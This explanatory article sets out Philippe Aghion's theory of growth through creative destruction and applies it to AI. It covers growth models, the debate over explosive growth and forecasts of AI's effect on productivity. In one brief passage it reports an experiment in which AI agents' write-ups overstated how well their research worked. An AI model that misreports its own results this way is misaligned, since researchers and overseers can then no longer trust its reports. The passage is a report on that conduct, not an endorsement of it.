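# Philippe Aghion's theory of creative destruction applied to artificial intelligence

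## The theory of growth through creative destruction

Creative destruction is the process by which new innovations displace older technologies and the firms that depend on them. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase famous in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), but he left no mathematical model. Philippe Aghion, a French economist at the Collège de France, and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt built one in a 1992 paper, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*. They shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2025). The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr for work on what made sustained growth possible.

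Aghion has since applied the theory to artificial intelligence, beginning with a 2017 paper with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. He expects AI to add substantially to growth, provided governments keep markets open to new firms. Some economists expect much less because they think AI will profitably take over only a small share of tasks in the coming years. Others think explosive growth is possible because machines that do research could help invent better machines, and growth rates would then rise without limit. Much of the disagreement is about how fast new ideas can arrive and who has reason to block them, both of which the 1992 model addresses.

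### The 1992 model

When Aghion and Howitt were students, the standard account of growth was Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which economies grow by accumulating capital. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so accumulation alone must eventually stop producing growth. Solow attributed continued growth to technical progress. Aghion and Howitt recall in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics* (2023) that he did not explain where that progress came from, which is the question their own model starts with.

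Producers of final goods make output y from an intermediate good, of which they use an amount x:

y = Ax^α, with α between 0 and 1.

One worker makes one unit of the intermediate good, and A is the quality of the best available version of that good. Each innovation is a new version that multiplies A by a factor γ, which is greater than one. The inventor patents the new version, drives the old one off the market and becomes the incumbent, the firm with the best current technology. The incumbent earns a monopoly profit, called the innovation rent, until somebody else invents the next version. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λn per period, where n is the amount of labour in research and λ is the productivity of that labour.

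The labour force L has to divide itself between research (n) and production (x). People move to whichever pays better, so in equilibrium the two must pay the same:

ω = λγπ(ω)/(r + λn).

The left side is the wage a worker earns in production. The right side is the same worker's expected return from research, which is the chance of success, λ, times the value of the patent that success would bring. The wage ω and the monopoly profit π are both in units of current quality A, so γ appears because the next innovator will earn profits on a product γ times as good. Profit falls as the wage rises, since labour is the monopolist's only cost. The interest rate is r.

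The owner of a patent earns a profit π each period until a successor makes the patent worthless, which happens at rate λn, where n is the number of people doing research. If V is the value of the patent and r is the interest rate, the return on holding the patent must equal the profit minus the expected loss, rV = π − λnV, so V = π/(r + λn). The term λn in the denominator represents creative destruction. When more people are expected to work on the next version, the current one has a shorter expected life and is less profitable to invent, so expected future research discourages current research.

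Every innovation lifts output by the factor γ, and λn of them arrive per period, so average growth is

g = λn ln γ.

For example, suppose α = 1/2, L = 1, λ = 1, γ = 1.2 and r = 0.05. The monopolist then charges twice its cost, so its profit equals its wage bill, π = ω(1 − n). The wage cancels from both sides of the arbitrage equation, leaving 0.05 + n = 1.2(1 − n), which gives n of about 0.52. Growth is 0.52 times ln 1.2, or about 9.5% per model period. These numbers are illustrative, since no economy has half its workers in research and a model period is not a year. In this example, the threat of replacement reduces the patent's value to about 1.7 periods of profit, from the 20 it would be worth with no successor in prospect.

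Suppose a new tool such as AI doubles the productivity of researchers, so that λ = 2. The share of labour in research hardly changes (from 0.52 to 0.53), because faster discovery also means faster obsolescence, but growth doubles to about 19.5%. This result assumes that the tenth innovation is no harder to find than the first. The same assumption implies that an economy with twice as many people should grow twice as fast. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers in rich countries had multiplied over the decades without a matching rise in growth. Any forecast depends heavily on whether ideas get harder to find and whether AI could overcome that difficulty.

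### Too little research, or too much

In the model, a market does not necessarily do the right amount of research, and two effects push it toward too little. First, an innovator earns nothing from later inventions that build on hers. Her successors all start from the higher quality level for free, so the benefit of her invention outlasts her profits. Second, even while her monopoly lasts, buyers gain more from the invention than she can charge them for.

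Economists call the opposing effect business stealing. When γ is 1.2, a newcomer's product is one-fifth better than the old one, yet it takes the incumbent's whole market. Society gains the improvement, but the rest of the newcomer's reward is a transfer from the previous innovator. The prospect of that transfer can draw too many people into research.

The market can do too little research or too much. The example above can't show which, because growth there exceeds the interest rate, making the discounted value of future output infinite. If r is 0.3 instead, that value is finite, and a planner maximising it would put 50% of labour into research, compared with the market's 41%. If γ is also cut to 1.1, so that each innovation is a smaller step, the planner would put in none, while the market would still put in 38%. The theory therefore makes a strong case for more innovation when advances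 are large and others can build on them, but a weak one when they are small and mainly move profits from one firm to another.

### The contradiction over rents

Incumbents in the basic model do no research, because a new version would only replace profits they already have, whereas an outsider would gain all of the profits. They also do not obstruct competitors, but real incumbents can buy up patents defensively, lobby ministers or acquire a rival before it grows.

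Aghion puts a contradiction at the centre of the theory. People innovate because they hope for rents, so an economy that abolished rents would get little innovation. But established innovators can use those same rents to keep out their successors, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Aghion and Howitt write that regulating capitalism "is primarily about how to manage this contradiction". In *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, Aghion told the journalist Matthew Partridge that in practice this means letting talented people enter a market and make money, then stopping them from using that money to keep others out.

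Schumpeter expected successful innovators to become conglomerates that would block further innovation, and capitalism to decline as a result. Aghion and Howitt agree that this is a danger, but argue that competition policy and other institutions can prevent it by keeping markets open to new firms. Their theory therefore depends much more on politics than its equations suggest. The model takes λ as given, but in a country where incumbents write the rules, λ is partly a political outcome.

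### Competition and the inverted U

The 1992 model predicts that more competition reduces innovation, because it reduces the rents that motivate firms to innovate. But in the 1990s Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that innovation in British firms rose with competition. Aghion and Howitt traced the model's failure to its assumption that only outsiders innovate. An outsider starts with no profit, so anything that lowers profits after the innovation lowers its whole reward. A firm already in the market gains only the difference between the profit it would earn by innovating and the profit it earns now. Competition may reduce its current profit by more than its profit from innovating, which strengthens its incentive to innovate.

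With Blundell, Griffith and Nicholas Bloom they rebuilt the model on this basis. In Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, each industry has two firms. Either they are level, "neck-and-neck", or one leads the other by a single step. A leader earns π₁, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms each earn a fraction of π₁ that depends on how well they collude. Competition, Δ, is one minus that fraction. A firm can also catch up by copying, at rate h, without doing any research. When the interest rate is negligible, the research effort of a level firm comes out as

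n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h,

which rises with competition. This is the escape-competition effect: life among equals has become less comfortable, so getting ahead is worth more. For the laggard the effort is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀,

which falls as competition rises. Catching up only earns it a place in a fiercer contest. The authors call this the Schumpeterian effect, since it is the mechanism of the 1992 model. Aghion and Howitt compare the two with a classroom that a brilliant new pupil joins: the best pupils work harder to stay on top, and those at the bottom lose heart.

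The inverted U arises because competition changes the mix of industries. When competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to innovate, so industries stay level for longer and more competition raises innovation most. As competition becomes fierce, one of the level firms quickly pulls ahead and the laggard is slow to catch up. Industries then spend more of their time with a leader and a discouraged follower, and further competition reduces innovation. For some values of h and π₁, however, one effect dominates throughout and the curve only rises or only falls.

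Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by one minus the average profit margin. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell. It peaked near the median industry's level of competition, at an index of about 0.95, or a margin of roughly 5% of sales after the cost of capital. A straight line fitted to the same data slopes upwards, which explains the earlier finding.

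Successful innovation can reduce competition, so a correlation between the two would not show that competition affects innovation. The team therefore used changes in competition caused by policy: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British merger authority. The estimates barely changed. The data also supported two other predictions: firms in more competitive industries were further apart in productivity, and the curve relating competition to innovation was steeper where firms had similar productivity.

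This is good evidence that the relation bends, but weaker evidence of where it bends. Spending on research and development showed the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. The data also end in 1994, and a turning point for British brewing, steel and textiles may not hold for cloud computing. The distinction between firms near the technological frontier and firms far behind it generalizes better. Aghion and various co-authors later found the same split among British firms and, for competition from imports, among French firms.

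The new model also partly resolves the contradiction over rents. Competition lowers a firm's profit if it doesn't innovate, while a patent raises its profit if it does. Both increase the incentive to innovate, so a government can protect inventions and expose entrenched firms to competition at the same time. Aghion, Howitt and Susanne Prantl reported support for this in 2015, using industry data from OECD countries.

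### The 2021 book and the Nobel lecture

*The Power of Creative Destruction* (2021), which Aghion wrote with Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel, presents the theory to general readers and uses it to make a political case. It argues that creative destruction has made societies rich, that incumbents will always try to block it, and that the state and civil society must work together to stop them. It calls for reforming capitalism rather than replacing it.

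They support the argument with economic history, much of which Aghion and Howitt also cover. Growth took off in Europe around 1800 and not in China, although China had led in many inventions. In their account, printing and cheap post let European inventors build on one another's work, and new property rights secured the inventors' rents. Rivalry between states also meant that no single ruler could block an invention throughout Europe, whereas in China the emperor chose which innovations to allow. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two regions can hardly separate these causes from the regions' other differences.

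South Korea makes a sharper case. A country's technology can improve in two ways, which Aghion wrote as a single equation in the slides for his prize lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*:

Aₜ₊₁ − Aₜ = μₙ(γ − 1)Aₜ + μₘ(Āₜ − Aₜ).

The first term is innovation at the frontier and the second is imitation of the world's best technology, Ā. Imitation adds a lot to growth when a country is far behind the frontier and almost nothing once it has caught up, so the country has to change its institutions along the way. Korea grew very fast from 1960 to 1997 with an economy led by large conglomerates, the chaebols, which became rich enough to resist stronger competition policy. The financial crisis of 1997–98 bankrupted some of them, including Daewoo, and weakened the rest. Productivity growth and patenting then increased, and new firms entered every industry. This timing fits the theory,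 although the crisis also changed many other things at once.

The book's last major claim is that a country need not choose between American innovation and European protection. In his slides, Aghion compares the 17.8% of Americans who live in poverty with 5.8% of Danes, and notes that Europe does poorly on innovation. He argues that innovation and protection reinforce each other when a country has competition, good schools and Denmark's combination of easy firing and generous support for the unemployed. Although the figures show a contrast between the two models, they don't establish that a country can have the best of both.

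Aghion gave his *Nobel Lecture* in Stockholm on 8 December 2025, and the *American Economic Review* published it in July 2026. He mentioned AI in only one sentence of the slides, at the very end, where he wrote that it has considerable potential for growth and job creation, but again only with appropriate policies. He gave more of his reasons elsewhere. He told Partridge that AI is an excellent tool for recombining old ideas into new ones, which is a rise in λ in the 1992 model. At the London School of Economics in early 2026, he warned of "a competition problem in AI" and doubted that institutions would adapt, according to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026).

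## How far AI could raise growth when some tasks stay hard to automate

In the 1992 model, a tool that makes researchers twice as productive doubles growth. But research, like most work, consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up some of them enormously and others hardly at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford worked out how this unevenness affects growth. Charles Jones had made the 1995 objection about the number of researchers. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. Their main conclusion is that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

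### Automating the production of goods

In their task-based model, output comes from many tasks. Labour does each task until somebody automates it, and capital does it afterwards. If β is the automated share of tasks, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, output is

Y = A[β^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The variable A is the general level of technology. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Here ρ is assumed to be negative, so the elasticity is below one and a scarce task limits total output. Tasks that are essential but hard to automate then become bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links.

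For example, suppose ρ = −1, A = 1 and L = 1. The equation becomes

Y = 1/[β²/K + (1−β)²],

so output can never exceed 1/(1−β)², however much capital the economy has.

| Capital | Output with half of tasks automated | Capital's share of income | Output with 90% of tasks automated | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 9% | 11 | 89% |
| 100 | 3.96 | 1% | 55 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0% | 100 | 0% |

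With half the tasks automated, increasing capital from 10 units to an unlimited amount raises output by only 10%. But with capital held at 100 units, increasing the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies output by 14.

Capital's share of income declines from top to bottom of each column because of Baumol's cost disease, which the American economist William Baumol described in 1967. As capital accumulates, automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them, even though they buy more. In farming, for example, machines made food cheap, and agriculture's share of GDP fell towards zero. Further automation pushes capital's share back up, so whether the share rises or falls overall depends on which effect is faster.

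The two forces can balance even when machines do almost everything. Suppose that each year machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. Workers move into the remaining tasks, so each gets more labour, and output eventually grows at a steady rate, which is 2θ when ρ = −1. If θ is 1%, output grows 2% a year. In the paper's simulation, capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third. Labour keeps about two thirds of income even as its share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because the remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

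This result holds only if automation never quite finishes and is the only kind of technical progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, either growth or capital's share usually keeps rising. Automation must also not outpace investment. With ρ = −1, if an economy invests 21% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, capital earns one third of income when growth is 2%. If θ rose above 8% in that economy, labour's share would fall towards zero. The result therefore shows that ordinary growth is possible with almost complete automation, but not that it is likely.

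### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to the idea production function. They simplify goods to Y = AL, so that income per person grows as fast as the stock of ideas, A. New ideas arrive at the rate

Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS),

where S is the number of researchers and F combines machines and people with the same bottlenecks as before. B and C depend on how many research tasks machines do. C rises with automation, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks.

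The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, as in the 1992 model. When φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces growth that keeps slowing, so steady growth takes an ever larger research effort. Economists usually mean this when they say that ideas get harder to find. When φ is below zero, even the absolute size of each year's advance shrinks if the number of researchers stays constant.

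If φ is below 1, a single burst of research automation makes the economy richer but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Steady automation does raise the growth rate. Machines become so plentiful that people are the only constraint, and the equation reduces to Ȧ = A^φCS, or Ȧ/A = CS/A^(1−φ). The right side stays constant only if CS grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ).

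Here g_A is the growth rate of ideas, and so of income per person. The number of researchers grows at g_S, and g_C is the extra growth in research effort that comes from concentrating researchers on fewer tasks. Without automation, g_C is zero and growth depends on the number of researchers, and population ultimately limits that number.

Long-run growth depends heavily on φ. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), cites an estimate for the whole economy that corresponds to a φ of about −2, assuming that doubling research effort doubles progress. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, long-run growth would then be a third of a per cent a year. Automation with a g_C of 2% would raise it to 1%.

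### When growth explodes

The 2017 paper also examines when growth would stop being steady. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, just as none could grow at 2% forever, but the two types describe how sharply growth would speed up.

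When the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires machines to do every task. If they do every task in making goods, output is Y = AK. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Output's growth rate rises without limit as A rises, which is a Type I explosion.

If machines instead do every task in research, the level of ideas A grows according to Ȧ = KA^φ, where K is capital. Capital grows along with ideas, so the equation behaves much like Ȧ = A^(1+φ). When φ is above zero, A becomes infinite in this simpler equation at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level of ideas. With φ = 1/2 and A₀ = 1, that happens after two periods. When φ is zero or less, automating research alone does not make A infinite in finite time.

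Partial automation can also cause a Type II explosion, but only if bottlenecks are weaker. In the authors' third example the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, output is Y = A^σK^αL^(1−α), and ideas grow in proportion to K^βA^φ. Machines do a share α of the tasks in making goods and a share β of those in research, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Output explodes if

σβ/[(1−α)(1−φ)] > 1.

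The left side measures the strength of a feedback loop in which ideas raise output, some output is invested in capital, and capital helps produce more ideas. If α, β and φ are all 1/2, it equals 2σ, so output explodes when σ exceeds 1/2, even though people still do half of all tasks. If φ is −2 instead, output explodes only when σ exceeds 3.

Aghion and his co-authors then give reasons to doubt that any of this will happen. Some essential tasks may stay hard to automate, and good ideas may become scarce. An AI could absorb more existing knowledge than any person, which would remove one cause of slower discovery, but it could not increase the number of good ideas left to find.

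Even if machines do every task, physical laws may limit how much some essential tasks can improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics has kept gains in power plants modest, and economic growth has not accelerated. Aghion and his coauthors also describe an economic limit: if new inventions replaced old ones very quickly, inventors would have too little time to profit from their work.

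### The case for explosive growth

Philip Trammell, an economist now at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the paper gives too little emphasis to its most important finding. He was one of two reviewers in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of signed public evaluations that shares the paper's title. As α approaches 1 in the condition above, so that machines do all the work of making goods, the left side grows without limit, whatever the value of φ. Full automation of goods and research therefore always produces a Type II explosion, however hard ideas are to find.

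Trammell wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result", but that the authors never quite state it. He also complained that they ended with the obstacles. In February 2023 the three authors replied that they agreed with all of both reviewers' points.

Trammell had also found a mistake in the proof of the third example, though the result still holds. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones now marks the last step as wrong and points to two corrected proofs, one by Trammell and one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that Jones calls elegant.

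Trammell and Korinek explain that labour limits growth today because an economy can always build more machines but can't build more workers. Full automation would remove that limit, since machines could replace labour in all production, including the production of more machines. The stock of machines would then grow exponentially even without new ideas, and faster than exponentially if each generation were better at building the next.

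They are less sure about automating research alone. At the economy-wide estimate of φ, automating research would raise long-run growth by only half, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But in semiconductors and software, progress has outpaced the growth of research effort, so a feedback loop confined to those fields could explode. They also calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

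Natural resources don't change the conclusion much in the near term. They earn less than 5% of income. If that share held steady, full automation of production would still multiply long-run growth more than tenfold. If resources were a bottleneck, they would eventually stop growth from accelerating, but only after a long time.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one field of research helps the others, and how higher output funds more research in all of them. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, or Type II explosion, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

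Seth Benzell, the other Unjournal reviewer, objected to the assumption behind the 2017 results that people always save the same share of income. In his models, young workers save for retirement out of their wages. Automation moves income from them to older owners of capital, who spend it. Saving then falls, sometimes enough to make later generations poorer. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving could not fall fast enough to stop a growth explosion, because the return on capital would keep rising and make saving ever more rewarding. Their argument is strong for a single investor with a long horizon but weaker against Benzell's case, in which much of the income goes to people near the end of their lives.

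Trammell has since given a different reason for caution in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two teams doing the same research achieve no more than one, so a million AI researchers would be useful only if they could divide up the work, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell still considers an explosion probable, but it would come later or not at all if the ability to work in parallel improves too slowly.

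### The case for weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that AI could speed up growth but argues that the large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

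Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines raised output mainly because firms kept using them for more tasks.

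Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the discovery of ideas, and ideas speed up automation in turn. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. The timing is uncertain. They asked ChatGPT's research tool when firms had automated which tasks, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

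Even the critics Jones and Tonetti have a version of their model in which growth explodes. The explosion takes decades rather than six years, partly because their model starts earlier. It includes the time needed to automate the remaining tasks, whereas Davidson and his co-authors calculate what happens once machines do all software research.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied the bottleneck model to individual fields of research. He took ρ = −1, close to an earlier estimate for the median scientific field, although that estimate came from differences among people rather than machines. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely good at what they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of those machine tasks, with microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratories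 unchanged, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The effect is much larger if infinitely capable machines also take over researchers' own tasks. Progress would then be at most four times as fast if they took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%.

### Can AI do all of the research?

Economists who expect AI to cause explosive growth and those who doubt it use similar equations. When bottlenecks are strong, growth explodes once machines do every task, but rises much less while people still do a few essential ones. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI can fully automate research, because automated researchers could then work on automating everything else.

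Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro provided a small illustration in mathematics when it proved the result that Aghion and colleagues had failed to prove correctly in their third example. Trammell had already proved it, so the AI did not settle an open question. Mathematics also suits AI because a mathematician can check a proof without building or testing anything.

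AI research falls in between, because most of it is code but the experiments take time and expensive chips. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

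Results differ when AI is tested on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated the results. The experiment covered only one method, and newer models may do better.

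*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar outcome in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the researchers behind the projects rejected the results.

These findings are compatible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that so far reaches only the low-hanging fruit. Such a robot could make the harvest much faster and still leave the high branches to people. Benjamin Jones's model also allows speed to double without machines taking over any more of the researchers' own tasks. A tenfold increase would be much stronger evidence of an approaching explosion, since in his model machines, however intelligent, would have to take over about half of those tasks to achieve it.

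## Estimates of AI's effect on productivity and jobs

Most forecasts for the next ten years exclude growth explosions and estimate how much AI will save on the work people already do. Two of the best-known use the same formula but differ by a factor of about ten. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, while Aghion and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, estimate 0.68 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's.

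### The comparison with electricity and computers

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel also made a simpler forecast based on earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electric motors. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. AI will raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if it matches the first wave, or by 0.8 points if it matches the second.

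Growth fell back after both waves, and Aghion and Bunel expect this part of AI's effect to end too, once the whole economy has adopted it. They also expect the gains to take time to arrive, as they did with electricity. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. It took about thirty years to get the gains, which came only when each machine had its own motor and could be placed anywhere. If AI takes as long, counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, its gains should arrive about now.

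This method attributes the entire acceleration to the new technology. *L'intelligence artificielle au service de l'innovation* (Bergeaud, 2025) cites economic historian Paul David's much lower estimate that electrification added 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to American growth between 1920 and 1950. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, so the range of 0.8 to 1.3 points is not directly comparable with a forecast of total factor productivity.

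### The task formula

Acemoglu's method adds up savings task by task. If a task becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the saving times that task's share of GDP. Over ten years,

gain in total factor productivity = E × P × C × S.

E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and P is the fraction of those tasks where using AI will be profitable. C is the average saving in labour costs, and S is labour's share of the value produced in those tasks.

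MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points changes as his inputs are replaced with theirs one at a time, from the top.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Points a year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
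| P, profitable fraction | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| C, labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| S, labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

E and P together multiply the result by 6.5, while the other two factors multiply it by 1.6. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and much less about how useful it will be there.

To estimate E, Acemoglu used a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Aghion and Bunel used one that examined the abilities each job requires and found about 60% exposure in the United States. That study did not measure exposure as a share of GDP, so they assume the GDP share is similar. Another task-based study they cite gives 18.5% for rich countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. The 60% figure is their weakest input and contributes most to the difference between their estimate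 and Acemoglu's.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the share of tasks AI could do profitably. They and Acemoglu both start from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to a whole decade, although it is based on current costs. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%.

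Acemoglu estimated C by taking the average of a 40% gain in an experiment on professional writing and a 14% gain among customer service agents. He left out an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, and they use about 25% for the customer service gain, the level it reached after a few months.

Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he argues that the experiments cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects smaller savings on the many tasks that depend on context and have no agreed right answer, which lowers his estimate to about 0.05 percentage points a year. In November 2026, the Stone Center, which he co-directs, still listed his 2024 inputs as his position.

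Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points and call 0.68 their median. That figure is actually the product of values they selected, with C at the top of its range and E near the top. Setting E, P and C to the middle of their ranges gives 0.43 points, which is still six times Acemoglu's figure.

### Newer inputs and other forecasts

The three experiments behind C appeared in 2023 and tested tools no newer than the first versions of ChatGPT. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares such experiments with data on how people use Anthropic's models. People in the experiments worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. With the usage data, the forecast rises from 0.06 points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2, although AI reaches about the same share of wages in both calculations.

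People turn to AI for the tasks where it helps them most, so usage data probably overstate the average saving, while experiments on old models understate it. A tenfold speed-up would save 90% of the labour cost of a task. If the average saving were 90%, Acemoglu's other inputs would give productivity growth of 0.22 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's would give 1.54. Better models would therefore bring Acemoglu's forecast up to Aghion's only if they also widened the range of tasks in which firms find AI worth using.

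Most other forecasts lie between the two. In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief first estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual growth in labour productivity. Their revised abstract, which the Japanese blog himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives 0.3 to 0.9 points for total factor productivity. Simulations from the International Monetary Fund, which BNP Paribas summarises, are lower, with world productivity rising by 1.8% to 2.4% over ten years, or roughly 0.2 points a year.

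Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) of the OECD also tested whether slow-improving industries would hold back the rest, as Baumol's cost disease implies. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, they projected gains for 65 American industries separately and found that this drag was usually small. Total productivity gains still came to as much as 0.9 percentage points a year. Because their method builds on Acemoglu's, their agreement with Aghion does not independently confirm his estimate.

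### The extra 0.4 points for new ideas

Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.68 percentage points covers only the production of goods and services. In September 2026, Aghion told a conference in Shanghai that AI's help in producing ideas would add at least about 0.4 points more, bringing the total to 1.08. He called 0.68 "only a lower bound", according to 陈 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

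The 0.68 comes from a formula that anyone can check, but the report gives no calculation for the 0.4. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel called the size of this effect "difficult to quantify". In *Job maker or job taker?* (2025), Aghion still thought it too early to measure AI's full effect on growth. His main evidence there that AI speeds up research was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in a materials laboratory, but MIT had announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in that paper's data.

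Bergeaud, who has worked with Aghion on other research, offers sounder but less direct evidence. He found that patents citing AI research had reached about 5% of all American patents by 2022. These patents receive nearly twice as many citations as others filed in the same month and technology class. Bergeaud warns that this does not show that AI caused the higher quality, and that it cannot be used to calculate AI's effect on growth.

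By Aghion's figures, American total factor productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 1988 to 1995 and by 0.4% a year from 2006 to 2019. If that growth came from new ideas, AI would have to make them arrive 50% faster than in the first period, or twice as fast as in the second, to add 0.4 points to annual growth. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, gains of that size are possible only if AI vastly improves much of what machines already do in research or takes over some of the researchers' own tasks.

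In June 2026 Aghion told an audience in Barcelona that new ideas would go on adding 0.3 points a year after the first decade, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026). Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) lend this some support. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI both keeps prompting further inventions and makes research itself more efficient, unlike inventions whose effect fades once everyone has them. But if ideas get harder to find, then under Aghion's own 2017 model AI would have to keep taking over more research tasks to add 0.3 points a year permanently.

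The 1.08 is therefore a calculated figure plus a judgement. The 0.68 is not a true lower bound either, because Aghion and Bunel's range starts at 0.07 and they did not account for weak competition among AI suppliers.

### What the productivity data show so far

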